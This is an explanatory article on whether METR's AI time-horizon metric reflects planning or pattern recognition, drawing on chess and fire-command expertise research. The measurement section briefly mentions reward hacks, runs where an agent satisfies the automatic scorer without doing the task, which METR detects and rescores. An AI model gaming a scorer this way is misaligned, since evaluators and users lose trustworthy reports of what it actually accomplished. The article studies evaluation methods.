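# Whether task-length metrics measure planning ability or recognition of familiar patterns

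## How task-length metrics work

A task-length metric rates an AI system by how long the tasks it can complete take skilled people. The best-known is the time horizon, which the research non-profit METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) has published for leading AI models since March 2025. If METR gives a system a time horizon of eight hours, it predicts that the system will succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. Many readers take a long horizon as evidence of planning, which means choosing present actions by their consequences several dependent steps ahead. People also get through long work by recognition, when a situation matches something they learnt earlier and a good move comes to mind without comparing alternatives. An AI system that finishes a day-long task may likewise have planned the work or recognised a familiar pattern.

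The answer also matters outside research. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's chart of rising horizons helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. A system that plans well could probably handle obstacles its training never covered, while one that relies on familiar patterns might get stuck on them even if it has a long horizon.

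### From timed people to pass or fail

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) set out the procedure, and METR has kept its main steps since. The procedure starts with a suite of tasks, most of them from software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The version that METR used for most of 2026 had 157 tasks from HCAST, a broad set of software tasks; five from RE-Bench, a set of harder problems in which the aim is to optimise something; and 66 short tasks written for the purpose. Each task has written instructions and an automatic scorer. An easy task may be to look up a fact, and a harder one may be to implement a function or train a classifier.

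METR then pays people to attempt the tasks and times them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these baseliners are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. A typical task receives about four human attempts. METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the effect of one very slow person. If one baseliner needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The result is the task's human completion time, which includes the time an outsider needs to get oriented. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's value instead.

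METR then tests AI agents on the tasks. An agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its use of them. METR does six independent runs per task, although a March 2026 note gives eight as the typical number. In each run, the agent works through many steps until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. A scorer marks the result as a pass or a fail. Automatic checks and human reviewers then look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent satisfied the scorer without doing the task. METR rescores those runs.

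METR calculates the horizon from whether each run passed or failed and the human completion time of the task. The calculation does not include how the agent reached its answer, so an agent that worked out a solution from scratch gets the same mark as one that reproduced a solution from its training.

### The curve and the two horizons

For each agent, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success at any task length. Let *t* be the human completion time of a task, *h* the agent's 50% horizon, and *b* a number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Then

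$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *t/h* is 1 and *p* is one half, whatever the value of *b*. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length. The odds of success, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*h/t*)^*b*, so every doubling of task length multiplies the odds by the same factor.

Suppose an agent has a horizon of 4 hours and a steepness of 0.86. A task that takes a person 48 minutes is a fifth as long as the horizon. Raising 0.2 to the power 0.86 gives about 0.25, so the agent's chance of success is 1/1.25, or 80%. A task that takes a person 16 hours, or two working days, is four times as long as the horizon. Raising 4 to the power 0.86 gives about 3.3, so the chance is 1/4.3, or 23%.

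METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve passes through 80%. Setting *p* to 0.8 and solving for *t* gives

$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/b}$$

which comes to 48 minutes for the agent above. An agent with the same 4-hour horizon but a steepness of 2 would have an 80% horizon of 2 hours, and only a 6% chance at a 16-hour task. Both would appear at the same height on METR's chart of 50% horizons, although someone deciding what to hand over to them would want to treat them quite differently.

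METR chooses the values of *h* and *b* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of sixteen counts as four tasks. For the confidence interval, METR resamples families, tasks and attempts at random from its data many times and refits the curve each time.

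One odd property of the fit is that failures on very easy tasks can *raise* the 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost no failures on tasks far shorter than the horizon, so when an agent fails a few of them, the fit flattens the whole curve, and a flatter curve can cross the 50% line at a longer task length. METR tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026 with a measured horizon of 12 hours. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed, which is strictly better than the model's real record, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. Fitting other reasonable curves changed this model's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2.

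A 50% success rate at a given task length could mean that an agent has an even chance at every task of that length, or that it always passes half of them and always fails the rest. According to METR, the truth is in between. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks, failed every attempt at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most tasks in that range, something other than length determined the outcome. It could have been familiarity, the kind of skill the task requires, or a quirk of its scorer. The curve averages over all of these factors and cannot be used to separate their effects.

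The same proportional increase in the horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost evenly elsewhere. Human time is therefore a poor guide to AI difficulty in that range, and moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

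### The suites and the doubling time

METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. The points fall near a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time, or how long the best models' horizon takes to double. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the regularity of the trend is a finding rather than a product of the method.

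The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks that most influenced the calculation mostly took contractors 8 hours or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, had a horizon of just under an hour. The best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months over the six years from 2019.

By the end of 2025 the best models were nearing the top of that range. In January 2026 METR released a second version, Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of 8 hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of those had times from baseliners, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

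With the new suite, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for the newer GPT-5, which made the trend line steeper. METR attributed the change mainly to the added tasks, which probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty. The new doubling time is just inside the old one's margin of error, 129 to 211 days, so the change doesn't prove that progress was faster than people had thought. It does mean that the measured speed of the trend depends partly on which tasks METR includes.

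Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its time horizon, at about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, however, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

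The intervals are that wide because the test has too few long tasks. To find the length at which an agent's success drops to half, METR needs plenty of tasks beyond that length, where the agent mostly fails, but Time Horizon 1.1 had none over 30 hours. A few results on the longest tasks could therefore change the estimate a lot. When METR left out the 15% or so of tasks whose text and solutions are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The same spring, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting code that had inflated recent horizons, and the fix lowered them by up to 20%.

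In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts only five tasks in the suite that are at least that long. METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | METR |
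| OpenAI o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 h to 66 h | METR, Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 8.5 h to 55 h | Metavert |

All of these results use Time Horizon 1.1. The first four predate the March correction, so they are probably somewhat off, especially for the stronger models.

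On November 20, 2026, METR released an update to address the ceiling. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with a 95% interval from 2.1 to 4.9. The update added tasks far longer than the old ones. It also added open-ended work that calls for judgment, where models remain weaker, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Most human completion times in the new suite are estimates, which is hard to avoid when a single attempt can take a paid professional a week or more. The top of the scale therefore depends on informed guesses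 about how long people would need.

A doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about ten in a year. At the ends of the interval, the yearly factor would be about five or about fifty, so 3.6 is only a rough estimate. It is clearly shorter than the seven months of the original trend, but less clearly shorter than the January estimate of 4.3 months for models since 2023, which had an interval of about 3.5 to 5.3 months.

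The doubling time is still more robust than any single horizon. METR treats human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis treating them as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual differences between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, which would raise the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length could change the slope, for instance if METR had assigned its strongest baseliners to its hardest tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for that with the public data.

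### What the number is not

The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is by how long it would take a human. METR explicitly rejects reading them as the length of time an AI can work alone. An agent usually finishes the tasks it passes several times faster than a person would. An agent with a 12-hour horizon may never have run for 12 hours during the test, and it need not be able to run that long without supervision.

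METR says agents are faster partly because many of them write code more quickly than people do. Agents also take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go where a person would try something, look at the result and try again, and they have less to look up. In those cases, the agent skips some of the searching and false starts that took up the human's time, as one would expect if the model had already learnt the needed pieces. But METR is describing agents in general and does not break this down by task length, so the explanation could hold for the two-hour tasks and not for the two-day ones.

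A long horizon doesn't mean that an agent can be trusted with all work of that length. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of economically valuable work, and its figures come mostly from software and related fields. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they have clear instructions and results that a program can score, and they seldom involve other people. Even on these tasks, an agent fails half the time at its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is more useful to someone who needs reliable work. For Opus 4.6, it was a little over an hour, compared with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

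METR also doesn't count work as one long task if someone could easily split it into independent pieces. If an agent solves a thousand separate maths problems in a row, and each would take a person an hour, it has done a one-hour task a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task. A thousand mathematicians could solve them all in an hour, since nobody would need to know what the others had found. The same applies to searching ten million words for a few facts, because each helper can take a different stretch of text.

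METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that can be understood only by someone who knows what has already been tried. Adding a thousand engineers would not shorten the work to an hour. Because the suite consists of tasks like this, an agent cannot lengthen its horizon just by repeating short jobs. It has to carry information from one step to the next and act on it.

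This rule brings the metric closer to measuring planning, which also involves steps that depend on one another. But the rule doesn't require the steps to be new to whoever takes them. An engineer who has repaired the same sort of system many times may know at each stage which fault tends to come next and what usually fixes it, and so may finish a long, tightly connected job without ever planning several steps ahead. A model trained on many records of such repairs could do the same.

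## How human experts combine recognition and search

Psychologists have studied experienced people like that engineer in many fields, but they know most about chess players. Every serious player has a numerical rating, millions of games are on record, and computer programs can judge almost any move. Looking ahead clearly helps in chess, so the best players might be expected to look furthest.

### What strong players say while they think

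The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot tested that expectation in experiments between 1938 and 1943. *Thought and Choice in Chess* (de Groot, 1978) describes them in full. He showed each player an unfamiliar position from a tournament game and asked them to choose a move as if they were playing the game themselves. The players thought aloud while he wrote down what they said. They ranged from club players to grandmasters, including the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

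De Groot compared how five grandmasters and five experts, the class of strong players just below master, analyzed one position. The grandmasters' longest line of calculation averaged 6.8 half-moves (single moves by one side), and the experts' averaged 6.6. One expert calculated ten half-moves ahead, while two grandmasters never went beyond five. The grandmasters considered an average of 4.2 different first moves, and the experts 3.4. But four of the five grandmasters chose a move that would almost certainly have won the game, and none of the experts did.

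De Groot concluded that the difference lay in what the players saw before they calculated. The grandmasters understood the position almost at once and knew where to look, so they calculated the lines that mattered. He granted that masters could calculate further than others when they had to, but thought this advantage was far too small to explain the gap in results.

The evidence is limited to ten players and one position. De Groot's experts were also strong players, so a comparison with beginners might have turned out differently. Thinking aloud captures only what a player can put into words, and Alekhine gave little more than a summary of his thoughts.

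The psychologist Dennis Holding later objected that de Groot had tested too few people to detect a real difference in search depth. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave the same position to 48 Swiss players, twelve at each of four skill levels. Neighbouring levels were about 200 rating points apart, a gap at which the stronger player can expect to score about three points out of four.

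| Level | Average depth (half-moves) | Positions considered | Different first moves | Minutes before calculating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 5.0 | 58 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Experts | 4.6 | 58 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Class A | 3.7 | 57 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Class B | 2.9 | 34 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Holding was partly right, because average search depth rose by about 0.6 half-moves for every 200 rating points, although only the difference between masters and Class B players was statistically reliable. However, masters considered about as many positions as Class A players, spread over half as many first moves. A Class A player searched the longest line in the experiment, 23 half-moves, and Gobet's view was that this player did not know when to stop.

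Gobet also checked whether search could account for the quality of the moves. A player's rating explained 29% of the variation in quality, and still explained 18% after he controlled for search depth and the number of positions considered. So strong players have some advantage beyond the amount they search. That advantage could be recognition, but Gobet did not measure recognition directly.

A further replication, *Expertise in complex decision making* (2011), used two positions and 22 players, six of them grandmasters. The grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the experts and Class A players, and both groups searched much faster than players in the earlier studies. The results otherwise fitted de Groot's conclusions.

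### Five seconds at the board

If strong chess players see more before they calculate, they should do better even when they see a position for only a few seconds. De Groot tested this in 1944 with four players, one from each class of playing strength. He showed them positions from obscure master games, most for ten seconds or less, and then asked them to reproduce the positions. Over fourteen positions, Euwe averaged 93%. De Groot, who took part as the master, averaged 91%, the expert 70% and the weakest player 52%. Euwe said that he always saw the pieces in groups rather than one by one.

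Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, added random positions as a control, which made this finding famous. They created these by scattering the pieces of real positions over the board. The real positions came from published games, half from the middle of a game, with 24 to 26 pieces, and half from near the end, with 12 to 15. They tested a master, a Class A player and a beginner. A player looked at a position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. If the player made mistakes on a real position, they got another five-second look and started again, until the position was perfect.

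After one look at a real middle-game position, the master put about 16 pieces on the right squares, the Class A player 8 and the beginner 4. In endgames, which have less structure, the scores were about 8, 7 and 4. On random positions, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real ones. The master's better memory was therefore limited to positions that could arise in a game.

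The chess master relied on familiarity with the parts of a position, which he had met in many other games, and not simply on memory of particular games. Chase and Simon gave the players nine more positions, from a book of puzzles. The master got 81% of the pieces right, against 49% for the Class A player and 33% for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine positions within a second, but he scored almost as well on the five he did not know (79%) as on those four (83%).

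Chase and Simon called these parts chunks. A chunk is a group of items that someone has seen together so often that memory can hold it as one unit, much as a word is easier to remember than the same letters jumbled. Short-term memory holds only about seven units in chess masters and beginners alike, but if one unit can be a whole group of pieces, a master can remember much more of the board.

Chase and Simon filmed the players in a second task, copying a position that stayed in view, to find out where one chunk ended and the next began. Pieces that a player placed after the same glance usually followed each other within two seconds. They also tended to be related, for example by defending each other, standing side by side, or being the same colour and type. Pieces placed before and after a new glance were related only slightly more often than expected by chance. The same pattern appeared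 when players rebuilt positions from memory, with two-second pauses in place of glances, so Chase and Simon treated each such pause as the border between two chunks.

By this measure, the master's chunks in middle-game positions had 2.5 pieces on average, the Class A player's 2.1 and the beginner's 1.9. The difference was larger for the first chunk each player recalled, at 3.8, 2.6 and 2.4 pieces. Over three quarters of the master's chunks were of three very common kinds: pawn chains, the usual shelter around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. Under the theory, all three players should have recalled about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per middle-game position and the beginner 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that the master might group chunks into larger structures, or fill in some pieces from general knowledge of where they tend to stand.

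The earlier experiments had only three players, but later experiments with more people support the main finding. Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 players with 25 people who did not know how the pieces move. They counted pieces as a chunk if a person recalled them consecutively on two separate attempts, rather than using pauses to identify chunks. In real positions, the two groups differed on nearly every property of their chunks, and the largest chunks of higher-rated players contained more pieces than those of lower-rated players. PsyPost's *Pattern recognition drives early chess skill development* describes an experiment with forty boards in which beginners also recalled more pieces from real positions than from random ones.

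Chess experts keep a slight advantage over weaker players when recalling random positions, although textbooks said for years that they lose it entirely. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected thirteen experiments with short exposures. In twelve of them, the strongest group recalled more of the random positions than the weakest, which would happen by chance less than twice in a thousand times. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment. Most of the other twelve were too small to show the difference reliably on their own. Players recall about one extra piece for every 400 rating points on random positions, compared with five on real positions.

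Gobet and Simon think masters' small advantage in recalling random chess positions supports the chunk theory. Someone who knows a huge number of patterns will find a few by chance even in a random position, as their computer simulation of chunk learning did. They ruled out lucky guessing because masters did not put more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did. Masters may also know the board itself better, for instance which squares are a knight's move apart.

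### From patterns to moves

All these experiments measure memory, and a person who can rebuild a position may not know what move to play. Chase and Simon believed that the patterns a master sees also bring good moves to mind, but they did not test this.

Gobet and Simon later extended the theory with templates, which make the link to action more explicit. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core and some open slots. The core might be the arrangement of pawns and pieces that usually results from a certain opening. The slots hold whatever varies from game to game, such as the square of a particular bishop. A template also leads to other knowledge, including plans that tend to work in such positions, moves worth considering and a judgment of who stands better. It may also lead to the template for an endgame that often follows, so a master can think from one type of position to the next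 without working through every move between them.

According to Gobet, templates affect search in two opposite ways. They make it easier, because good moves come to mind quickly and the slots help a player keep track of an imagined position. They also make it less necessary, because a player who can judge a position doesn't need to calculate beyond it. This could explain an odd result Gobet cites from the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma. In sharp positions with a ten-minute limit, players of about master strength considered 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster considered only 23 and looked less far ahead. Players may first learn which moves go with a pattern, which lets them search further, and only later learn to judge the resulting positions well enough to stop early.

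If this is right, how much a player searches is a poor sign of how much they rely on recognition. Beginners and grandmasters may both search little, beginners because every step is an effort and grandmasters because the answer is already clear.

### Fire commanders and the conditions for intuition

The psychologist Gary Klein found a similar mixture of recognition and looking ahead among people who have to decide within minutes or seconds. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986). The researchers had expected commanders to choose between two options, but most commanders said they had thought of only one and acted on it.

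Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. A commander recognises the situation as a familiar type, and so knows which signs to watch, what will probably happen next, which goals are realistic and what action normally works. In a routine case, the commander takes that action. If there is any doubt, the commander first imagines carrying it out step by step in the current conditions, which Klein calls mental simulation. If the action works in imagination, the commander goes ahead. If it runs into a problem, the commander adjusts it, and if no adjustment helps, imagines the next most plausible action.

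In one of Klein's cases, a commander had to lift a woman off the metal supports of a highway sign. He imagined using one kind of harness, saw how the lift would go wrong, then imagined another and rejected it too. Next he thought of a ladder belt, could imagine it working, and chose it without ever comparing the three options with one another.

Commanders who recognize a type of fire also expect it to behave in a certain way, and they take it as a warning when it doesn't. Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a kitchen fire. The lieutenant did not know why, but he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards because the main fire had been in the basement.

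In Klein's model, recognition supplies the options, but commanders also look ahead by simulating them mentally, so they do not rely on familiar patterns alone. The main difference from a chess player's search is that commanders consider one option at a time and stop at the first that is good enough. Klein's evidence is less direct than the chess experiments because it comes from interviews held after the event, when commanders may have forgotten options they had dismissed in an instant.

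Klein and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, disagreed about whether such judgments should be trusted. They wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together to explore their differences, and found that they mostly agreed. Both thought that skilled intuition is recognition, and that it deserves trust when two conditions hold. First, the environment must be regular enough for visible signs to be reliable evidence of what will happen or what will work. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

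An environment can be regular even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker players sometimes lose with good hands, but the odds are stable, so players can learn them. Fire commanders and experienced nurses also work with informative signs, and they often see the results of their decisions. By contrast, Kahneman and Klein saw little reason to trust anyone's intuition about long-term share prices or distant political events, because the available signs predict these so poorly that no amount of practice would help.

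Bad feedback can mislead even a confident and experienced person. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease. Kahneman and Klein therefore warn against using confidence as a guide, since people with worthless intuition can feel just as sure as people with excellent intuition.

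Chess meets both conditions unusually well. Its rules never change, similar positions recur, and players learn within hours whether they won or lost. Recognition should therefore work about as well in chess as it does anywhere, and experts in less regular fields may be able to rely on it less than findings from chess suggest.

### What extra thinking adds

Even within chess, several researchers think that the chunk theory overstates the role of recognition. Holding and Reynolds (1982), in *Recall or evaluation of chess positions as determinants of chess skill*, tested memory for positions separately from choice of moves. They used partly random positions so that familiar patterns would help little. Players up to expert strength saw each position for a few seconds and then tried to rebuild it. As in Chase and Simon's experiment, the stronger players did no better than the weaker ones. But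 the stronger players chose better moves when they were all given time to study the same positions.

In an experiment with partly random chess positions, stronger players found better moves even though they remembered the positions no better than weaker players did. Holding took this as evidence that skill depends on searching and on judging the positions that a search leads to. But the experiment doesn't rule out the chunk theory, which attributes skill to recognising familiar patterns. The partly random positions could still have contained some of these patterns, and Gobet and Simon cite a later study by Lories in which stronger players recalled the same positions better when they had a full minute to look. A player with time to think will also soon imagine positions that look more normal than the starting one, and can recognise patterns in those.

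Another approach is to limit the time for search and see how much skill remains. Burns (2004), in *The effects of speed on skilled chess performance*, used results from blitz chess tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the time in a normal tournament game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ordinary ratings. If skill came mainly from slow search, players' rankings in blitz and slow chess should have differed more. Burns also found that the time limit narrowed the gaps between players, but less so among stronger players, as one would expect if they depend more on fast processes.

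Burns's figure measures how players compare with one another, not how well they play. If every player made twice as many mistakes in blitz, the ranking could stay the same. A short time limit also does not eliminate search. The 2011 replication of de Groot's experiment found that strong players also search faster, so some of the skill that remains in blitz may be rapid calculation.

In *Visualization, pattern recognition, and forward search*, Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count the blunders that the same 23 grandmasters made in hundreds of slow and rapid games. The grandmasters made substantially more blunders in rapid games, and worse ones. They also played rapid blindfold games, in which they had to keep the position in their heads without seeing the board. Chabris and Hearst were surprised to find that the grandmasters blundered about as often in these games as in ordinary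 rapid chess. Chabris and Hearst concluded that forward search and the ability to picture positions matter more in top-level chess than the chunk theory implies.

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues measured how much chess players gain by thinking longer about a move. Players thought aloud about tactical problems, and a chess program evaluated the first move they mentioned and the move they finally chose. The final move was better on average, for both experts and weaker players and on both easy and hard problems. If experts relied on recognition alone, further thought should have added little, at least on the easy problems. However, tactical problems have one clearly best move that calculation can find, so extra thought probably helps more with them than in quiet positions.

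It is hard to measure how far chess players look ahead, because nobody can observe it directly and players' own accounts are incomplete. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) studied a simpler game, in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a four-by-nine board. They built a computer model of a human player that scores a position by its features, such as three pieces in a row with an open end, and then explores the most promising continuations in a growing tree of moves. Like people, the model sometimes overlooks a feature. The researchers adjusted it to predict each person's moves as accurately as possible, then used the depth of its tree to estimate how far that person looked ahead.

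The fitted depth increased with expertise, both in the laboratory and among a much larger number of people who played on their phones. Experts also overlooked fewer features, so the quick reading of a position improved along with the search that builds on it. The depth is an estimate that depends on the model, but the model also predicted response times and eye movements. The game is new to most people and has no centuries of published theory to learn from, which may be why depth mattered more clearly than in de Groot's experiments.

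Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, used more than 12 million online games to study when players bother to search at all. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish choose a move after looking one step ahead and again after looking fifteen steps ahead, and measured how much better the second choice was. The larger the improvement, the more a player stands to gain by thinking.

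Chess players took longer over positions where a deeper Stockfish search helped more, and the relationship was stronger among better players. Thinking time is only an indirect sign of search, and Stockfish does not think like a person. It plays the same move as a human in about 35 to 40% of positions. But such differences should largely average out over millions of games. Better players seem to know when a position needs calculation. They have to sense this before calculating, so they probably rely on recognition to decide when to search.

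### When a familiar answer hides a better one

Recognition can also stop a search too early. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. In experiments in the 1940s, Abraham Luchins had people solve puzzles about measuring water with three jugs. After several puzzles that all needed the same long method, most people kept using it on puzzles that had a much shorter solution.

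In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested whether a familiar solution keeps strong chess players from finding a better one. They made problems with two solutions, one that every experienced player knows and a less familiar one that was better. In one problem, a famous pattern led to checkmate in five moves, while another route took only three. The players had to find the shortest win. For comparison, the researchers changed the position slightly so that only the shorter solution worked.

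Many players who could find the short solution in the changed position missed it when the familiar one was available. With the familiar solution present, experts performed at about the level of players three standard deviations, or some 600 rating points, below them. The strongest players were the least affected, although one might expect them to be the most rigid if expertise were only a growing store of habits.

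In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report that expert players who had found a familiar solution kept looking at the squares that mattered for it, even though they said, and believed, that they were looking for a better one. Their first idea was still influencing their search. The effect has limits, because experts do not fall for a familiar move that is an outright blunder, and their gaze gradually leaves it. They are most at risk of missing a better solution when the familiar one is good enough to pass a check.

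Familiarity can also improve search. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet compared chess experts who specialised in different openings, the standard ways of starting a game. The players were about equally strong overall, but each recalled positions and solved problems better when they came from their own opening. The advantage was worth about one standard deviation of general skill, or 200 rating points. Players also considered fewer moves, and followed them further ahead, in familiar positions than in unfamiliar ones.

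Experts recognise more patterns than novices do, and they also search. How much they rely on each depends on the task, the time they have and how well they know that kind of problem. The same person may plan further ahead in a familiar position than in an unfamiliar one, because recognition has already narrowed the options.

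## What counts as planning, and what counts as recognition

Human experts combine recognition with search, so a long time horizon in an AI system could reflect either. Two common arguments, one for recognition and one for search, rely on the horizon alone, and each has a weak premise.

### Two arguments about a long horizon

The argument that a long horizon shows planning runs as follows:

1. Tasks that take people longer require planning further ahead.
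2. An agent that completes such a task does so by planning.
3. An agent that can plan on these tasks can also plan on unfamiliar ones.

If all of this is true, a rising horizon means AI agents can plan further ahead, even in settings where nobody has tested them.

How long a task takes is only loosely related to how much planning it requires. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay critical of METR's metric, compares Claude Shannon, who took about five years to develop information theory, with the explorer Roald Amundsen, who took about three years to get through the Northwest Passage. It would be odd to call Amundsen's achievement three fifths as hard. METR's tasks are much more alike than these two, though. A January note from METR (2026) describes the horizon as an amount of serial human labour, so longer tasks in the suite probably contain more steps that depend on earlier ones. A reader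 of the essay replied that the trend has been regular enough to be useful even if nobody can say what length measures. That is a fair defence of extrapolating the horizon, but it doesn't show whether agents plan.

The premise that agents complete long tasks by planning is weak, because METR scores only the result, and an experienced engineer can finish a long repair by recognizing familiar patterns. Without this premise, there is also little reason to expect the ability to complete long tasks to carry over to unfamiliar ones. Even an agent that does plan might plan well only on familiar tasks, just as chess players look further ahead in the openings they usually play.

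Sceptics argue the opposite:

1. Human experts solve long problems by recognition.
2. AI models have learnt from far more examples than any human expert.
3. Therefore the models succeed by recognition too.

The claim about human experts is exaggerated, since experts also search and choose better moves when they do. The argument's weakest premise, which sceptics usually leave unstated, is that learning from examples can produce only recognition. If a system can learn from examples how to work out consequences, the number of examples it has seen does not show whether it is planning or recognising patterns.

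### What happens when the task changes

A machine can recognize a task by using a stored answer or a template. A stored answer is a solution, kept from training, to the same task or a near copy of it. A template is a learnt solution pattern with slots to fill in for the case at hand, like the templates of chess masters. An agent that plans looks several dependent steps ahead and revises its choice of actions when their consequences change. All three can produce the same correct solution, so telling them apart requires changing the task.

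Suppose that in a four-hour programming task, an agent must move an online shop's orders into a new database format while the shop stays open. Engineers have a standard method for this. They create the new tables, have the shop's software write each new order to both the old and new tables, copy the old orders across, check the copies, switch the shop to the new tables and delete the old ones.

If the shop's code is public, the model's training data may include the finished solution. The agent would then write the solution almost at once, perhaps including details of the original that the task doesn't mention. Suppose the original solution deleted cancelled orders, and a tester changes the task so that the shop must keep them. An agent that reproduces a stored answer would still delete them.

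An agent with a template would keep the cancelled orders, because that only changes what goes into a slot. To expose the template, the tester needs a change that makes the standard method fail. Suppose the server's disk can hold only one and a half times the existing data. An agent that follows the standard method would start copying and fill the disk halfway through.

An agent that plans would compare the size of the data with the free space before starting. It would see that a full copy cannot fit, and might move the orders in batches, deleting each old batch after checking the new one. If the tester then doubled the size of the disk, the agent could make a full copy instead.

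| Change to the task | Stored answer | Template | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tables have new names | Probably fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The shop must keep cancelled orders | Deletes them anyway | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| The disk cannot hold a full copy | Fills the disk | Fills the disk | Changes the method in advance |

Real results would be harder to interpret. Engineers also have standard methods for crowded disks, so an agent could succeed by following a different template. It could also start a full copy and switch to batches only after hitting the error, which shows that it can react to a problem but not that it foresaw one. To tell the difference, a tester would have to look at what the agent did before the disk filled up. Failure is ambiguous too, since an agent may choose a good plan and then make a mistake carrying it out.

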